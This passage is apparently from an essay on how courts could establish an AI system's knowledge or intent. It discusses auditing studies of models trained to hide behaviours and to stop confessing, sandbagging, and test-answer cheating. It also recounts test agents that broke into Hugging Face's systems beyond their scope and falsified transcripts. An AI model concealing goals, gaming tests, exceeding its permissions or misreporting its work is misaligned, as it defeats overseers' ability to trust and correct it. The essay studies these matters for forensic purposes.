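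Training can also make a model less likely to admit to a behaviour it still has. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) produced 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models often confessed when asked directly. After the researchers trained them not to, they confessed far less often but kept the behaviours. When the researchers pushed a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, it often admitted to faults it didn't have. Friedl and colleagues have also proved that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honest answers. For these reasons, a court shouldn't treat either a denial or a confession as decisive.

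### What a positive result is worth

Suppose the expert's probe detects 90% of the conversations in which an agent knew that its claim was false, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A judge might conclude that an agent the probe has flagged was almost certainly lying. But that also depends on how common such lies are. If the agent knew in 10% of cases, 1,000 conversations divide up like this:

| | Agent knew | Agent didn't know | Total |
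| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe flags the conversation | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Probe doesn't flag it | 10 | 855 | 865 |

The probe flags 135 conversations, and the agent knew in 90 of them, so a positive result is right about 67% of the time. If the agent knew in only 1% of all conversations, a positive result would be right about 15% of the time, and if it knew in half of them, about 95%.

The calculation is quicker with odds. The probe is 18 times as likely to flag a true case as a false one (90% ÷ 5%), so a positive result multiplies the odds by 18. Odds of 1 to 9 become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. A positive result from a second probe with the same error rates would raise them to 36 to 1, but only if the two probes make their mistakes independently. If the expert trained both on the same conversations, they will often make the same mistakes, and the second result may add almost nothing.

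Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. A figure of 67% would meet that standard, though it falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and courts are often reluctant to decide a case on a statistic alone.

The expert has to justify all three numbers. The 10% should come from cases that reached her in the same way as this one. If she examined this conversation because of the fire, she needs to know how common lies are in conversations that lead to such accidents. If she scanned all the shop's conversations and brought the court one that the probe flagged, she needs the rate across all of them, which may be much lower.

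The error rates should come from tests on similar models, because Cooney's probes did much worse on models trained to hide their beliefs. If detection fell to 60% and false alarms rose to 20%, a positive result would be right only 25% of the time. The expert should also disclose every probe she tried, because 20 independent probes, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm on an honest agent.

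### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can test how often investigators are right by giving them a model in which someone else has planted a hidden goal or behaviour. In a 2025 audit summarised by Sheshadri and colleagues, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective. This is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to establish an error rate.

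In another 2025 audit, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately underperformed on capability tests. The auditors couldn't identify these models from their inputs and outputs alone.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore started using AI investigators, which can repeat it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI investigator the model from Marks's audit. The investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, partly because it fixated on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the rate to 42%.

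Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate their 56 models. When Haiku could only chat with a model, it identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The rate rose to 58.0% with the most useful extra tool, in which another AI model wrote many varied openings for the investigated model to continue.

Tools that read or changed the target's activations helped less, and only on some models. The researchers taught some targets their behaviour through documents describing it, and used two methods to train them not to confess. On those targets, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% after the weaker training, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points after the stronger training.

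Sometimes the investigator got the right clue from a tool but missed its meaning. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers. A tool showed that the target's activations represented the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't discover the cheating.

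These success rates probably overstate how reliable the investigator would be as a witness. It made ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right, whereas a court needs one answer. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the results also don't show how often the investigator would accuse a model that had none, and the base-rate calculation requires this false-alarm rate. Many of the planted behaviours were tendencies, such as flattering users, which a model can have without having a goal in Sartor's sense.

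### Knowing and reckless states in the brain

Neuroscientists have tried to detect legal states of mind in people. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (Jones, Montague and Yaffe, 2020) describes an experiment in which 40 volunteers in a scanner each decided 125 times whether to carry a briefcase across an imaginary border. Each time, they saw how likely a search was and between one and five briefcases, exactly one of which contained contraband. They would receive one of the briefcases at random.

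A volunteer who agreed to carry the only briefcase knew it held contraband. When there were several briefcases, a volunteer who agreed to carry one took a 20% to 50% risk that it held contraband, which the researchers treated as recklessness. The scanner tracked blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. The researchers trained a classifier on the scans of all but one volunteer, tested it on the remaining volunteer's scans, and repeated this for each volunteer.

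The classifier was right 71% of the time for volunteers who learned the risk of a search first, but only 32.1% of the time, worse than chance, for those who saw the briefcases first. Jones and colleagues think there may be a difference in the second group that the scanner can't detect. But the order of the pictures doesn't affect whether someone knows what is in a briefcase, so a good test for knowledge shouldn't depend on that order. Similarly, the heater expert should check that her probe gives the same result whether the customer mentions her son before or after asking about the switch.

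Another difficulty is that the knowing and reckless volunteers saw different pictures. The brain areas that helped to identify recklessness included the occipital cortex, which mainly processes vision. Jones and colleagues note that this area is sometimes involved in uncertainty, but part of the signal might have come from seeing several briefcases. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group on which the classifier failed saw the same pictures.

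The researchers compare the 71% with earlier studies in which ordinary people, acting as jurors, confused knowledge with recklessness about half the time under some conditions. The comparison is loose because the jurors were classifying descriptions of what someone did. The classifier gives each scan a number between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose the threshold for "knowing". A lower threshold catches more people who knew but also wrongly flags more who were only reckless. An expert should choose the threshold before seeing the defendant's score.

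Jones and colleagues say their experiment has implications for policy but "not for forensic evaluation of individual defendants". A scan shows a person's state during the scan, not during the crime. They also can't be certain what the volunteers knew, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of decision. For an AI system, replaying a conversation avoids the first problem if the weights and records survive, but the other two also apply to probes.

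### What motivated OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the program that scored their tasks worked, rather than to steal solutions.

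The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files. To study motives, they had an AI model label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and an interest in solutions or in records of other attempts in 89. These figures barely distinguish the two motives, because an agent could have both. The conclusion depends more on the model's judgement of each agent's main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR adds that the motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might have wanted the records for some purpose other than finding a solution.

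The agents' beliefs support the conclusion. Many were already very confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a solution. They had also worked out how to produce the final answers, but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Wanting the answer doesn't explain why an agent that already had it joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the belief about the scorer was false.

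The agents were also unusually frank in their written reasoning. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" and carried on. Some seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't see their reasoning, and METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on such reasoning. Both facts make the admissions more credible, because the agents had less reason to write for an audience.

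Even so, the percentages are rough. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had no time to inspect the motive labels in detail. The model they used for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, made errors elsewhere in the inquiry and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, although every case METR found was a small test. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text.

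The inquiry also could not intervene on the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. With access to it, investigators could have told copies exactly how the scorer worked and checked in a sealed simulation whether they still joined the attack. Without such a test, the finding is reasonable evidence of what most of these agents were pursuing, but much weaker evidence about any one of them.

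According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants fuller inquiries into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. It accepts that these inquiries could take weeks or months.

### Questions for the expert

A court or investigator could ask an expert who claims that a system knew or intended something:

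- Which system do you mean: one run of the model, the model with its tools, or the company?
- Did you examine the same version of the model and the exact text it had at the time, and could anything have altered the records?
- What did you expect to happen when you changed the state, and what did an unrelated change of the same size do?
- How often does your method find the truth when someone else knows the answer, and how often does it accuse a system that has nothing to hide?
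- How common are true cases among cases like this one, and why did you test this one?
- How many probes, layers and thresholds did you try?
- Did anyone train the model on its written reasoning, or on what it says about itself?
- What else could explain the same evidence, and did you test for it?
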